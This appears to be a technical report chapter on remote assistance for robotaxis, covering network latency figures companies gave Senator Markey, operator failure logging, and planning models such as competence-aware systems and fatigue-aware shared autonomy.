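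An industry group's target delays for remote driving are 100 milliseconds for video from the vehicle and 20 milliseconds for commands to it. Fezeu and colleagues found that one camera could meet the needs of remote driving most of the time, but that the longest delays remained a safety concern. When the signal went from good to poor, video frames took about 48% longer to arrive. When the vehicle turned corners and its connection switched back and forth between network cells, delays rose by up to 85%. A connection with an acceptable average delay can therefore still be poor at an intersection where the vehicle needs help.

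A second network can cover some of these gaps. In Modena, Italy, Cauchi and colleagues sent the same video over 5G and a network of roadside radios from a car moving at about 30 km/h. The roadside link dropped out wherever the car left its coverage, but 5G kept the video going. A second link doesn't help if both fail together, which a power cut or a fault in a shared cable could cause. Private networks avoid competition from other users. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes using one to drive a car from about 150 km away at speeds common in cities. However, a robotaxi that goes wherever passengers want has to rely mostly on public coverage.

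Poor video quality can limit an operator even if the link is fast. Neumeier asked viewers, 70 of whom had suitable screens, to rate compressed clips of ten real driving scenes. In eight scenes, the typical viewer thought the picture was good enough for remote driving at one or more levels of compression. In two rainy scenes, one at night and the other at dawn or dusk, the typical viewer thought even the best picture was not good enough. The viewers did not drive, but their ratings suggest that a single minimum data rate won't suit all conditions. An agent answering questions needs a clear picture as much as a remote driver does, because having more time to look doesn't restore details that compression has removed.

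### Latency figures from the companies

Markey's letters asked for average and worst-case delays. The replies, together with answers to follow-up questions, contain several different kinds of figure.

| Company | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | Median, one-way |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | Usual range, one-way |
| May Mobility | 500 ms | Worst case |
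| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One-way |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | One-way, by direction |
| Aurora and Tesla | None | |

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres but no worst case, so one message in twenty could take over a second. Motional's figures add up to a round trip of 380 milliseconds. If both directions take equally long, which Waymo hasn't said, its round trips would take 300 milliseconds for US centres and 500 for those abroad. Comparing Waymo's one-way 150 milliseconds with the 300-millisecond round trip in Neumeier's experiment would make its link look twice as fast as it is.

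Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the network route, noting that its two US sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the extra 100 milliseconds of latency for agents abroad undermines this argument. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km between the Philippines and California, so distance alone accounts for about half of the difference. Waymo's argument therefore fails for sites across an ocean, although it works for sites within one country.

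### The dispute over remote assistance

These figures cover only part of the time a car waits for an answer. Waymo wrote to Markey that the total wait is "a matter of seconds" on average. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, the total is 5.5 seconds with 250 milliseconds of latency each way and 5.3 seconds with 150, so moving the agent to the United States would shorten the wait by less than 4%.

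The companies say latency matters much less for remote assistance than for remote driving, because their software keeps control of the vehicle and can reject outdated guidance. Markey's office doubts this, and notes that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. It suggests that May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 milliseconds may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation.

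*Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the requirements for remote assistance as only slightly looser than those for remote control, whereas the companies claim a larger difference. But the companies are right about over-correction, because an agent who sends a single answer isn't continuously steering the car. The 300-millisecond result from remote driving therefore doesn't apply. If a stopped car needs an agent to identify which lane is closed, a half-second delay hardly matters because the closure is unlikely to change in that time.

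An agent's answer can be out of date when it arrives if the question is about something that changes quickly. A gap in traffic can close within a second, and a school bus can switch on its lights while the agent is typing. Assuming a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, an agent who watches live video until the moment of answering relies on a picture that is half a second old when the car gets the reply. An agent who decides at first glance and then spends five seconds entering a path relies on a picture more than five seconds old, and a pedestrian can walk seven metres in that time. The agent's way of working can therefore affect the age of the picture far more than the network does.

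The vehicle's final check should catch a pedestrian who has stepped into the path, but it may miss an outdated answer about a signal, just as it missed the wrong answer in Austin. Nobody can give a safe limit on delay without experiments on remote assistance, and one limit is unlikely to suit every question. Researchers could estimate these limits by delaying recorded scenes by different amounts and counting the answers that are wrong by the time the vehicle would act on them.

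### Link failures and human errors

A company that logs only "no valid answer in time" can't tell whether the connection or the operator failed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 help requests go unanswered. In 12 cases the link failed before the request arrived, in five no operator was free, and in three an operator saw the request but didn't give a valid answer in time. The whole service failed on 2% of requests, but the operators failed on only 3 of the 983 that reached them, or 0.3%. Retraining operators could prevent at most three of the failures, while adding a second mobile network might prevent 12.

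Four timestamps are enough to separate link delay from agent delay in most cases: when the vehicle sends the request, when it appears on the agent's screen, when the agent replies, and when the reply reaches the vehicle. The company should also save the video as the agent saw it. The vehicle's own recording may be sharper, so a reviewer who relies on it could blame the agent for missing something that the compressed video didn't show.

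Some failures are caused by both the operator and the link. If an operator misreads a blurred picture instead of asking for a better one, the log should record both the wrong answer and the poor link, because recording only one would hide how link quality affects people. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. A remote driver who brakes late because the picture is delayed can seem slow to react unless the latency at that moment is also recorded.

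### Stopping when the link fails

Vehicles can't wait indefinitely for a lost connection to return, so companies design them to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one and come to a controlled stop. Nuro's enter a safe state if they lose connectivity completely. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and it tells agents to escalate a problem if latency becomes significant. The companies' letters to Markey contain no figures on how often such stops succeed.

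The vehicle first has to distinguish a failed link from a brief interruption. If it stops for every interruption, it will stop unnecessarily, perhaps in traffic, but waiting too long during remote driving leaves it moving without a driver. At 50 km/h, a car that waits half a second before braking travels 7 metres, then needs another 24 metres to stop at the braking rate in Neumeier's example. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car with the same delay and braking rate stops within 5 metres. A low speed limit therefore reduces the danger from a lost connection as well as from over-correction.

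A minimal risk condition removes the need for an immediate human answer, but not every stopping place is safe. A stationary car can be hit from behind or delay an ambulance, as in San Francisco. Markey's office also objects that companies assume the car can pull over without the guidance it requested. This objection is strongest when the software has misinterpreted the scene, because the same error could affect where the car stops. It is weaker when the software has interpreted the road correctly but can't determine, for example, whether a closure applies to the car.

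Stopping also leaves the trip unfinished. The car may be able to continue once the connection returns, but if the connection doesn't return, a remote operator can do nothing and someone has to go to the car.

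## Competence defined against a fixed, perfect operator

Fatigue, queues and bad connections change how an operator responds, and a machine that plans around its operator needs some model of those responses. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* uses about the simplest model that could work, treating the operator as one person whose habits never change. The machine learns those habits from experience. The researchers call a machine that plans this way a competence-aware system.

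### The task, the levels and the feedback

The model has three parts. The domain model describes the task as a Markov decision process with a start, a goal and a positive cost for each step. Its transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), cover only what happens when the machine acts alone.

The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy, L, and the cost of working at each, such as time spent waiting for a remote operator. Its autonomy profile, κ, gives the levels that the machine may currently use for each action in each state. Some of these limits are permanent. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives as examples a law against driving autonomously in a school zone and an ethical rule against handing control to a drowsy person. Other limits are provisional, and the machine can get them lifted.

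The feedback model describes the operator, who can approve, refuse, override or stay silent. The feedback profile, λ, gives the probability of each response for a given state, action, level and the level the machine has just used. The last of these matters because an operator who is already watching may respond differently from one who is interrupted. The machine typically starts by treating all responses as equally likely and updates λ with each one it receives. It also estimates τ(s, a, s′), the probability of ending in s′ when the operator takes control, and includes a penalty for the burden that helping places on the operator.

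The level determines how these probabilities combine:

| Level | Operator's part | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Performs the action | τ(s, a, s′) |
| 1, verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | λ(approve) × T(s, a, s′), plus λ(refuse) if s′ is the present state |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can override | λ(silent) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| 3, unsupervised | None | T(s, a, s′) |

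If a car has an 80% chance of completing an overtaking manoeuvre once approved, and the operator approves 90% of requests, each request has a 72% chance of leading to a completed manoeuvre. The planner treats the operator's habits like any other source of uncertainty, so it may choose a longer route to avoid a junction where the operator usually refuses.

### The formal definition

The competence of the system for action a in state s is

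χ(s, a) = argmin over l in L of q(s, (a, l); λ_H).

Here l is a level of autonomy, λ_H is the operator's true feedback distribution, and λ is the machine's estimate of it. The function q gives the expected total cost of performing a at level l and then following the best policy to the goal, when the operator responds according to λ_H. "Argmin" selects the level with the lowest expected cost, or equivalently the highest expected reward.

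Competence in this sense applies to one action in one state, so a car's competence might be level 3 for driving down an empty road and level 0 for turning left at a blind junction. Competence is usually the highest level that the operator allows, but if a distrustful operator keeps overriding the car at level 2, level 1 can be the better choice.

A system is level-optimal in a state if it acts at its competence there, and its level-optimality is the share of states where this is true. A system that can do little alone can still score high. For example, a car that hands every turn to a human is fully level-optimal if that is always the best choice.

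### Gated exploration and the convergence theorem

The machine can learn how the operator responds at a level only by using that level, and trying a higher one could be dangerous. Gated exploration therefore requires the operator's permission to use a new level. The machine picks at random from its present level and the levels next to it, with probability proportional to e^(−q), where q is a level's expected cost. If the present level has an expected cost of 3 and the next one up has an expected cost of 2, the machine picks the higher level about 73% of the time. If κ doesn't yet include the chosen level, the machine asks the operator. If the operator says yes, κ includes the level from then on.

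Basich and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that if a system starts with only acceptable levels and explores this way, it will never use a level its operator would not allow, a property they call level-safety. This safety is judged by the operator's standards, so an operator who overrates the machine can permit a level at which it crashes.

The main theorem concerns where this learning ends. The system converges to level-optimality if:

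- the operator's responses follow a fixed distribution that depends only on the current state, action and level (including the level just used);
- the machine keeps encountering every combination of state and action;
- a chain of adjacent levels, all acceptable to the operator, connects the starting level to the system's competence;
- the machine follows gated exploration, and stops exploring once further feedback has no expected value.

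With enough responses, the estimated frequencies approach the true ones whatever the starting estimate of λ, and the machine can then calculate the optimal level. The 2022 proof assumes that each response is an independent draw from λ_H, but a tired operator's mistakes come in clusters, which violates that assumption.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of responses grows without limit, so it gives no bound on how long that takes. Its second condition also conflicts with efficient operation, because a robot that has found a good route stops visiting other places and so stops learning about them.

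### Simulated deliveries and streets

In the original experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus with crosswalks and doors. At these obstacles it could at first only request approval or have a human perform the action. On a fixed route, it shifted towards the two extreme levels:

| Share of actions taken at | Start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
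| Level 0 (human acts) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (approval) | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| Level 2 (supervision) | none | 50.0% | none | none |
| Level 3 (robot alone) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After 150 deliveries the robot was close to 100% level-optimal in the states it could still reach, but only about 90% across the whole map, because it no longer visited the rest. With random destinations it took about 450 deliveries to approach 100% everywhere. The two experiments needed roughly 275 and 375 responses from the operator. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses.

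Basich and colleagues later simulated a car driving around Amherst, Massachusetts, with operators of different consistency. An operator with a consistency of 0.8 followed a set rule 80% of the time and otherwise responded at random. The car became level-optimal in every state it could reach, but needed about twice as many responses from this operator as from more consistent ones. It also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where it would have needed more help.

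These are good results for learning speed, but the test was easier than it looks, partly because all the operators were software. The researchers also note that, given a perfect model of the operator's feedback, levels 1 and 2 (approval and supervision) were never the best choice in the 2022 simulations. The car had to learn only where a human should drive and where it could drive alone. It used levels 1 and 2, where a real operator's attention matters most, only as intermediate steps.

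### Features missing from the model

A perfectly consistent operator can appear erratic if the robot's model omits what the operator is responding to. For example, if an operator lets a robot open light doors but not heavy ones, and the model represents both only as "closed door", the approvals and refusals seem random. The theorem still applies, but the robot may converge to a needlessly low level of autonomy.

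*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, the 2020 follow-up by Basich and colleagues, adds a way to find such gaps. The robot looks for a situation it has met at least 30 times but still cannot confidently predict the response to. It then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with the responses, retrains the feedback profile on three-quarters of the data, and keeps the feature if predictions improve on the remaining quarter. With random destinations, the modified robot became nearly 100% level-optimal. On a fixed route, the unmodified robot stayed below 40% in the states it visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the modified one. The method missed the features of crosswalks on that route because the robot used only one crosswalk and had no others to compare it with.

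In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues ran a similar simulation for 200 deliveries, and the modified robot found all four missing features. The unmodified robot scored about 93% across all states from the start and barely improved. Most states contain no obstacle and need no help, so a robot can score 93% and still choose poorly at the doors and crosswalks. The researchers also tried the method on a small wheeled robot, which learned to take a longer route through doors it could push open.

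One of the four features was the time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic that the robot couldn't measure. It could also stand in for operator fatigue. If an operator refuses more requests late at night because of tiredness, the method may add the hour to the model and treat the street as harder at that time. This would improve predictions until the company changed its roster.

### One operator who never changes

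Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein later listed three strong assumptions in the original model: there is only one operator, the operator is perfectly consistent, and the operator's performance is perfectly safe and never varies.

The assumption of a single operator fails for any pool of agents. In the 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype car and found that the drivers' patterns differed. One feature of the driving situation correlated at 0.29 with one type of override for the first driver and at −0.04 for the second. The researchers write that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, but their table includes one of −0.55. Either way, no single feature explained most of the overrides. Two drivers can't show how much operators differ in general, but the researchers reasonably conclude that no feedback profile fits everyone.

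The list slightly misrepresents how the original model treats consistency, because the model does allow some random error. A simulated operator with a consistency of 0.8 responds at random 20% of the time. If there are only two options, half of those responses are right by chance, so the operator is wrong just 10% of the time. But these errors go in both directions and are equally common at any hour, whereas tired people mostly miss things, and their misses cluster in time.

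The researchers accept that an operator's responses may change at first, as the person gets to know the machine, but argue that the responses will settle if the machine's abilities stay fixed. They suggest initial training and standard criteria to speed this up. In one simulation, the car still learned quickly from an operator whose consistency started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 per trip, but that operator was perfectly consistent after four trips. A real operator's responses may never settle, because fatigue returns with every night shift and software updates keep changing what the machine can do. When Mahmud and colleagues simulated a drone operator who was sometimes busy, the original model levelled off at 78% level-optimality because it averaged the operator's different conditions.

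### Takeovers that always succeed

In the 2022 simulations, an operator who takes control always completes the manoeuvre. This assumption also guarantees that the planning problem has a solution. Basich and colleagues show that a system with only level 1 can get stuck forever if its operator refuses every request, which leaves the problem without a solution. Adding a level at which the human always finishes the job, even with a high penalty, prevents this.

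Real takeovers can fail. Remote drivers steer less accurately over a delayed link, and the operator in Tempe didn't intervene in time. The model could represent such failures through τ, which may include crashes, but crashes are rare, so estimating their probability would take many takeovers. If a takeover has a basic cost of 10 and a crash has a cost of 1,000, an operator who crashes even once in 100 takeovers doubles the expected cost of level 0. Stopping or taking another route would then be better in some situations that seemed to call for a human.

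The 2022 paper treats fatigue from repeated manual control as a burden on the operator that does not make their responses worse.

### How a tired or hurried operator shifts the learned level

The costs in the 2022 driving simulation show how much operator errors can change the result. Apart from the cost of the turn itself, having a human drive costs 10, being supervised costs 1 plus 10 for each override, and asking for approval costs 2 plus 3 for each refusal. Instead of requiring the operator's permission for level 3, the simulation lets the car try it if the estimated chance of an override is below 15%.

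Suppose one in five of the car's planned turns at a blind junction is unsafe, but the car's model treats every turn as certain to succeed. An alert operator overrides all the unsafe turns. Supervision then costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the 20% override rate keeps level 3 closed. A tired operator notices only half of the unsafe turns, so the override rate falls to 10% and level 3 opens. Because level 3 has no human cost, the car moves up to it. With nobody watching, one in five of the planned turns is unsafe and goes ahead, up from one in ten under the tired operator.

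Level 3 can also open when the operator is tired only some of the time. An operator who is alert for 60% of the turns, and catches only a quarter of the unsafe ones in the other 40%, has an average override rate of 14%, which is low enough.

The mistake is then hard to detect, because the car receives no overrides at level 3. It also persists, because gated exploration adds permitted levels but never removes them. The simulated threshold can't independently refuse permission, since it uses the same override data as the car. A real operator could, but one who has missed half of the unsafe turns is likely to overestimate the car's competence.

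A hurried operator can also make the learned level too low. Suppose the car can only ask for approval or hand over the turn, and the operator drives after each refusal. Asking carries a penalty of 2, plus 13 if the operator refuses. With a careful operator who refuses the unsafe 20%, the average penalty is 4.6, well below the 10 for handing over. A hurried operator who refuses anything that needs a second look might refuse 65%, which raises the average to 10.45. The car then hands over every turn, which gives the operator even more to do. If the hurried operator instead approves everything without looking, the learned level will be too high. Because the direction of the error depends on which mistake the operator makes, an evaluator can't correct for hurry or fatigue with a fixed allowance.

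### The case for the simplification

A robot needs far less data if it treats the operator as fixed. Suppose it needs 30 responses in each of 100 situations, or 3,000 in all. To learn separately about three operators, each rested or tired and with a good or bad connection, it would need 36,000. Many of those combinations would be rare, and the robot might wait months for a tired operator with a bad connection at a particular crosswalk. Pooling the data gives a usable estimate much sooner, and the estimate is nearly right if operators vary little.

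The assumption also makes the guarantee possible, because learning can converge to the operator's true responses only if those responses stay the same long enough. A similar guarantee for changing operators requires a description of how they change, and that description can be wrong too.

Learning from feedback also works when the machine has no information about the reason for a restriction. An operator may override a robot because of black ice that its sensors can't detect, and the robot can still learn to request help there. This adds no work for the operator, because the data come from help the machine needed anyway.

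These advantages make the model a sensible starting point for a machine with one regular, well-rested supervisor, but it is a poor fit for a robotaxi fleet with agents on night shifts. The calculation above also suggests that a company should worry more about missed errors, which look like evidence that the machine is doing well, than about needless refusals, which waste time but show up in the records.

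### Fit with a supervisor

A more basic objection is that this quantity measures how well a machine fits its supervisor rather than its skill. A mediocre car with a trusting supervisor can have higher competence than an excellent car with a nervous one. One simulated operator in the 2022 paper takes over when another vehicle is waiting behind the car, which lowers the car's competence even when the car is right to wait.

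*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* states that competence does not measure the machine's own abilities, and Mahmud and colleagues also separate it from technical capacity. Basich and colleagues define it this way partly to avoid setting an arbitrary performance score above which a machine counts as competent, although their simulations still needed an arbitrary override threshold for permission.

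The 2020 paper's introduction confusingly describes "true competence" as the highest level a system can handle without human overrides. By that description, any machine has the highest possible competence if its supervisor never intervenes. The formal definition avoids this problem only if q includes the real cost of the machine's failures, but the model for the car at the blind junction included no such costs. The method assumes that the domain model is accurate enough wherever the operator lets the machine act alone, so it depends on the operator to keep the machine out of situations where its model is wrong.

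The definition is still useful despite this objection. A delivery robot deciding whether to ask for help needs to know how its actual operator will respond, which it can't learn from a measure of skill alone. But χ isn't enough for a regulator comparing two companies' cars, because a change of staff could raise or lower it without any change in the software. The regulator would also need a separate measure of technical ability, taken under conditions that don't depend on either company's operators.

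## Operators whose condition is hidden

A shared-control system that assumes its operator's reliability is constant plans for an average of that person's good and bad hours. It would make better decisions if it could account for the operator's current condition, but it cannot directly observe whether a remote operator is tired or skilled. Its planner can assume that fatigue follows a schedule, infer fatigue from the operator's results, or use sensors.

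### Fatigue after a fixed number of tasks

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, used a timetable to plan surveillance flights for a drone. The conference version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015), gives the details. The drone flies itself between six waypoints while a human operator aims its camera. If a picture is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again. In the main example, a fresh operator gets a good picture 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload, and the two workloads are equally likely.

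In the model, both of the operator's success rates fall to a fraction f of their original values once the operator has made T attempts. With T = 10 and f = 0.7, average success drops from 85% to about 60% after the tenth attempt and stays there.

An ordinary Markov decision process is enough for planning because a count always shows whether the modelled operator is tired. In the simulations, missions took longer when T or f was lower, although fatigue seemed to matter less than the operator's initial accuracy. This is partly because of the durations chosen for the model. A tired operator needs about half an extra attempt per good picture, and each attempt means circling for 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 time units per picture, compared with 60 for flying each stretch. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and describe their numbers as "fictional".

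A more serious problem is that people tire after different numbers of attempts. If someone is exhausted after four, a planner with a threshold of ten will still treat them as alert for the next six, however bad their pictures are.

*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) instead lets the system observe the operator's attention level and request more attention. In its example, a robot arm places a large object correctly 50% of the time by itself and 75% of the time under human control, but the human can take over only when attentive. A system could plausibly know that an operator is attentive if the operator has just confirmed it, but drowsiness is harder to detect.

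### Performance profiles

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) infers each operator's condition instead of taking it from a timetable. Each operator has one or more performance profiles, such as "alert" and "tired". A profile gives the probability T_j(s, s′) that the situation changes from s to s′ when an operator with profile j is in control. The machine's controller also counts as an operator, usually with a single profile. At each step, the planner chooses which operator takes control.

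An operator's profile can change over time, and the chance of a change depends on whether the operator is working. The active operator model covers the operator in control, who may get tired, and the dormant operator model covers the others, who may recover.

The planner can see the situation but not the profiles, so this is a mixed-observability Markov decision process. The planner therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each profile. After an operator has acted, the new belief in profile k is proportional to

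Σ b(j) × T_j(s, s′) × P(k | s, j),

where the sum runs over all profiles j, b(j) is the old belief in j, and P(k | s, j) is the chance of changing from j to k while working. The belief shifts towards the profiles that made the result likely, then allows for the chance that the profile has changed since. For an operator who is not in control, only the dormant model changes the belief, because there is no result to learn from.

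In many other shared-control systems, the uncertainty is about the operator's goal rather than their condition. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), for example, the software estimates what the person is trying to do and adjusts its assistance to match. This helps when a command is unclear, but it doesn't show whether the person giving it is tired.

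### Alert or tired

Costen and colleagues' main example adapts the drone problem so that either the human or the machine can take the photos. An alert human takes a good photo with probability 0.9, a tired human with probability 0.3, and the machine with probability 0.6.

Suppose a human operator is alert half the time and succeeds with probability 0.9 when alert and 0.3 otherwise, while the machine always succeeds with probability 0.6. The human's average success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the machine's, so a planner given only the averages would rank them equally. A planner given the human's current state would use the human when alert and the machine otherwise, and would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

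The planner can approach that figure by learning from results. If it starts with even odds and the human takes a bad photo, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the human is alert as

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

After a good photo, the probability that the operator is alert is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. A bad photo is stronger evidence than a good one because it divides the odds of alertness by seven, while a good one triples them.

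These beliefs are enough to choose who takes the next photo. If the human's state hasn't changed, the human will succeed with probability 0.75 after a good photo but only 0.375 after a bad one. The machine succeeds with probability 0.6, so it should take over after a bad photo. The expected success rate for the second photo is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.69. Seeing one result therefore provides 60% of the benefit of knowing the human's state. Letting the human take the first photo didn't lower the expected success rate, because the machine would have done no better.

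The planner can't correct a mistaken belief about the human while the machine is working alone. An alert human takes one bad photo in ten, and after a bad photo the planner may never let the human try again. A dormant model with some recovery reduces this problem. If a resting human has a 5% chance of recovering during each photo the machine takes, the planner's belief that the human is alert rises from 0.125 to above 0.5 after 11 photos, and a planner that considers only the next photo would then let the human try again. The drone example has no recovery because Feng's version had none.

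### The fatigue formula

In the drone example, an alert human becomes tired after each task with probability

1 − (1/2)^(1/n_f).

An operator's chance of still being alert after n tasks is (1/2)^(n/n_f), so n_f is a half-life, the number of tasks after which that chance is 50%. Costen and colleagues describe it as the average number of tasks before a human gets tired, but that average is higher. If n_f is 7, the chance of becoming tired is about 9.4% per task and the average is 10.6 tasks. If someone measured an average of seven tasks, the correct n_f would be about 4.5, and entering 7 would overestimate the operator's endurance by about half.

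The table shows how the formula and the photos combine when n_f is 7 and the planner initially assigns probability 1 to the human being alert.

| Photos taken by the human | Belief in alertness if all are good | Belief if only the first is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 52% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |

If the photos continue to be good, the belief that the human is alert levels off at about 86%, because each good photo offsets the added chance of fatigue. A counter with a threshold of seven would instead treat the human as fully alert for seven photos and tired from then on, whatever the results.

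The formula is still a crude description of fatigue. It gives an alert person the same chance of becoming tired at every task, however long the shift has lasted, and ignores the time of day. Costen and colleagues suggest estimating n_f from fatigue studies and cite Dawson and Reid's, but converting hours awake into a number of tasks requires further assumptions.

### Drones and Angry Birds

Costen and colleagues tested the belief-based planner against two simpler planners over 2,000 simulated drone flights. One used Feng's fixed threshold. The other picked the human's state at random, using the probabilities from the fatigue formula but not the photos. The belief-based planner used the least petrol, although all three averaged roughly 520 to 545 units.

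The gap was small partly because flying between waypoints uses most of the petrol, at 60 units per move. A repeated photo uses 20. Over four waypoints, the machine would use about 53 units on repeats on average and a permanently alert human about 9, so even a perfect choice between them could save only about 44.

The more useful test gave the planners a wrong model, with n_f set to 7 while the simulated human's true value ranged from 1 to 13. When the human tired sooner than expected, the fixed-threshold planner used much more petrol because it kept relying on the tired human. The belief-based planner switched to the machine in response to bad photos, so its petrol use stayed closer to that of a planner with the correct value.

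Another test hid the operator's skill from the planner. It used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players fire birds at pigs with a catapult. The level had five birds and six pigs, and before each shot the planner chose whether the "human" or the machine would take it. One of two programs played the human for the whole game. The skilled one had won an Angry Birds competition for software in 2013 and 2014, while the other picked a pig at random and ignored obstacles. The planner had to infer which program it had from at most five shots.

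The belief-based planner hit more pigs than one that treated the human as a fixed mixture of the two programs, but only when there was real doubt about which program was playing. When nearly all games used the same program, the two planners did about equally well. A belief-based planner that wrongly assumed a 50:50 mix did not do significantly worse than one that knew the true mix.

These results show that a planner can recover from a wrong starting belief or a wrong rate of fatigue. The success rates for each profile were always accurate, so the results don't show whether it can also recover from wrong profiles. The drone's alert and tired states were probabilities in a simulation, and the Angry Birds profiles came from 150 recorded games by each program. A company would have to estimate such profiles from real people without knowing for certain when they were tired.

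### Hard scenes that look like fatigue

An operator may fail because the task is hard. Suppose that when fog obscures a photo, an alert human succeeds half the time, a tired human 20% of the time, and the machine also 20% of the time. After a failure in fog, the probability that the human is alert falls from 50% to 38%. A planner that doesn't account for the fog uses the ordinary success rates and calculates that probability as 12.5%. It then switches to the machine, although in the fog the human still has a 32% chance of success and the machine has only 20%.

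Machines that request help are especially prone to this mistake because they mostly send people their hardest cases. Fatigue and difficulty can also rise together, as when night falls towards the end of a long shift. Costen and colleagues let success rates depend on the situation, which solves the problem only if the machine can detect what makes a scene difficult.

*Initial Task Allocation for Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams with Attention-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adjusts an operator's performance in a simulated image-checking task with two separate weights, one for fatigue and workload and one for task difficulty. To estimate these weights for real people, a company would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same operator's results. It could, for example, show recorded scenes to several rested operators and count how many got each one wrong.

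### Rare errors

In the drone example, a planner can quickly infer tiredness from results because a tired human fails seven times as often as an alert one. A remote agent's errors should be much rarer. Suppose a rested agent gets 0.5% of answers wrong and a tired agent 1%. An error doubles the odds that the agent is tired, while a correct answer reduces them by only about 0.5%. Starting from even odds, a planner would typically need about 1,100 answers from a tired agent to become 90% sure that the agent is tired. At one answer a minute, that would take about 19 hours, more than twice the length of a Waymo shift.

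The drone can also detect immediately whether a photo is good, whereas a robotaxi may never receive evidence that an operator's answer was wrong. In Austin, the car that received the wrong answer about the school bus drove on without a crash, so nothing it detected would necessarily have lowered its estimate of the agent's reliability. A planner that counts every uneventful outcome as a correct answer will come to overestimate its operators' reliability.

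### Sensors and behaviour

Sensors can provide evidence of an operator's condition before the operator makes a mistake. Suppose a camera that tracks eye closure raises an alarm in 90% of the periods when an operator is tired and 10% of those when the operator is alert. If the planner initially treats the two conditions as equally likely, one alarm raises the probability that the operator is tired to 90%. Reaching that probability from the operator's results alone would take about 1,100 answers. But if operators are tired only 5% of the time, only about one alarm in three will be correct. Repeated alarms may add little evidence, because the same glasses or drooping eyelids can set off the camera each time.

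Real measurements are often much less accurate. In the experiment with remotely controlled robot arms, Liang and colleagues compared their software's estimates with labels the operators assigned after watching recordings of their own work. The estimates matched 26% of 5,107 labelled moments. Since operators spent most of the task focused, software that always estimated "focused" would probably have scored higher.

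A general-purpose model that used only physiological signals recognised 99% of the stressed moments but was right just 8% of the time overall, because it also labelled many other moments as stressed. It hadn't been trained for this task, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Facial expressions were also misleading, as some operators looked tense while concentrating and others smiled while confused. The labels for fatigue may also be unreliable, because people often fail to notice it.

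The way operators work can provide evidence of their condition without a camera or heart monitor. University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired* describes a model that estimates fatigue from the wording of emergency doctors' notes. Higher fatigue scores were associated with a 19% lower yield from tests for heart attacks, and the scores tracked this yield more closely than a count of recent shifts did. This doesn't prove that fatigue caused the worse decisions, because a crowded department could affect both a doctor's writing and the choice of patients to test. A remote agent who picks answers from a menu leaves much less text to analyse, although response times and corrections might serve a similar purpose.

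Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify operators' mental workload. Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. A difficult street scene can both slow an operator's answer and raise their heart rate, so a system that uses both signals may still misclassify the effect of a hard question as fatigue.

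### One operator shared by several robots

*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a group of robots that share one human of unknown ability. Each robot calculates how much better it expects to do with the human's help than without it, and submits the difference as a bid. The human helps the robot with the highest positive bid. The robots then use the result to update their shared belief about the human.

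Sharing the belief means that the outcome of a minor task provides information about an important one. In one test, the human's chance of success was 0.1 + 0.9θ on many of one robot's low-value tasks and 0.05 + 0.8θ on some of another robot's high-value tasks, where θ is an unknown ability between 0 and 1. If all values of θ are equally likely at first, the human has an expected 45% chance of success on one of these high-value tasks. One success on one of these low-value tasks raises that to 56%, and one failure lowers it to 32%.

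A robot that considers only its own tasks would undervalue information about the human, so Costen and colleagues add a bonus for requests that reduce uncertainty about the human. The robots learned too little when the bonus was too small, and made requests that achieved little beyond learning when it was too large. With a moderate bonus, bidding did as well as planning for both robots together and took 2 minutes per decision, compared with 10.5 for joint planning. With three robots, joint planning took about 193 minutes.

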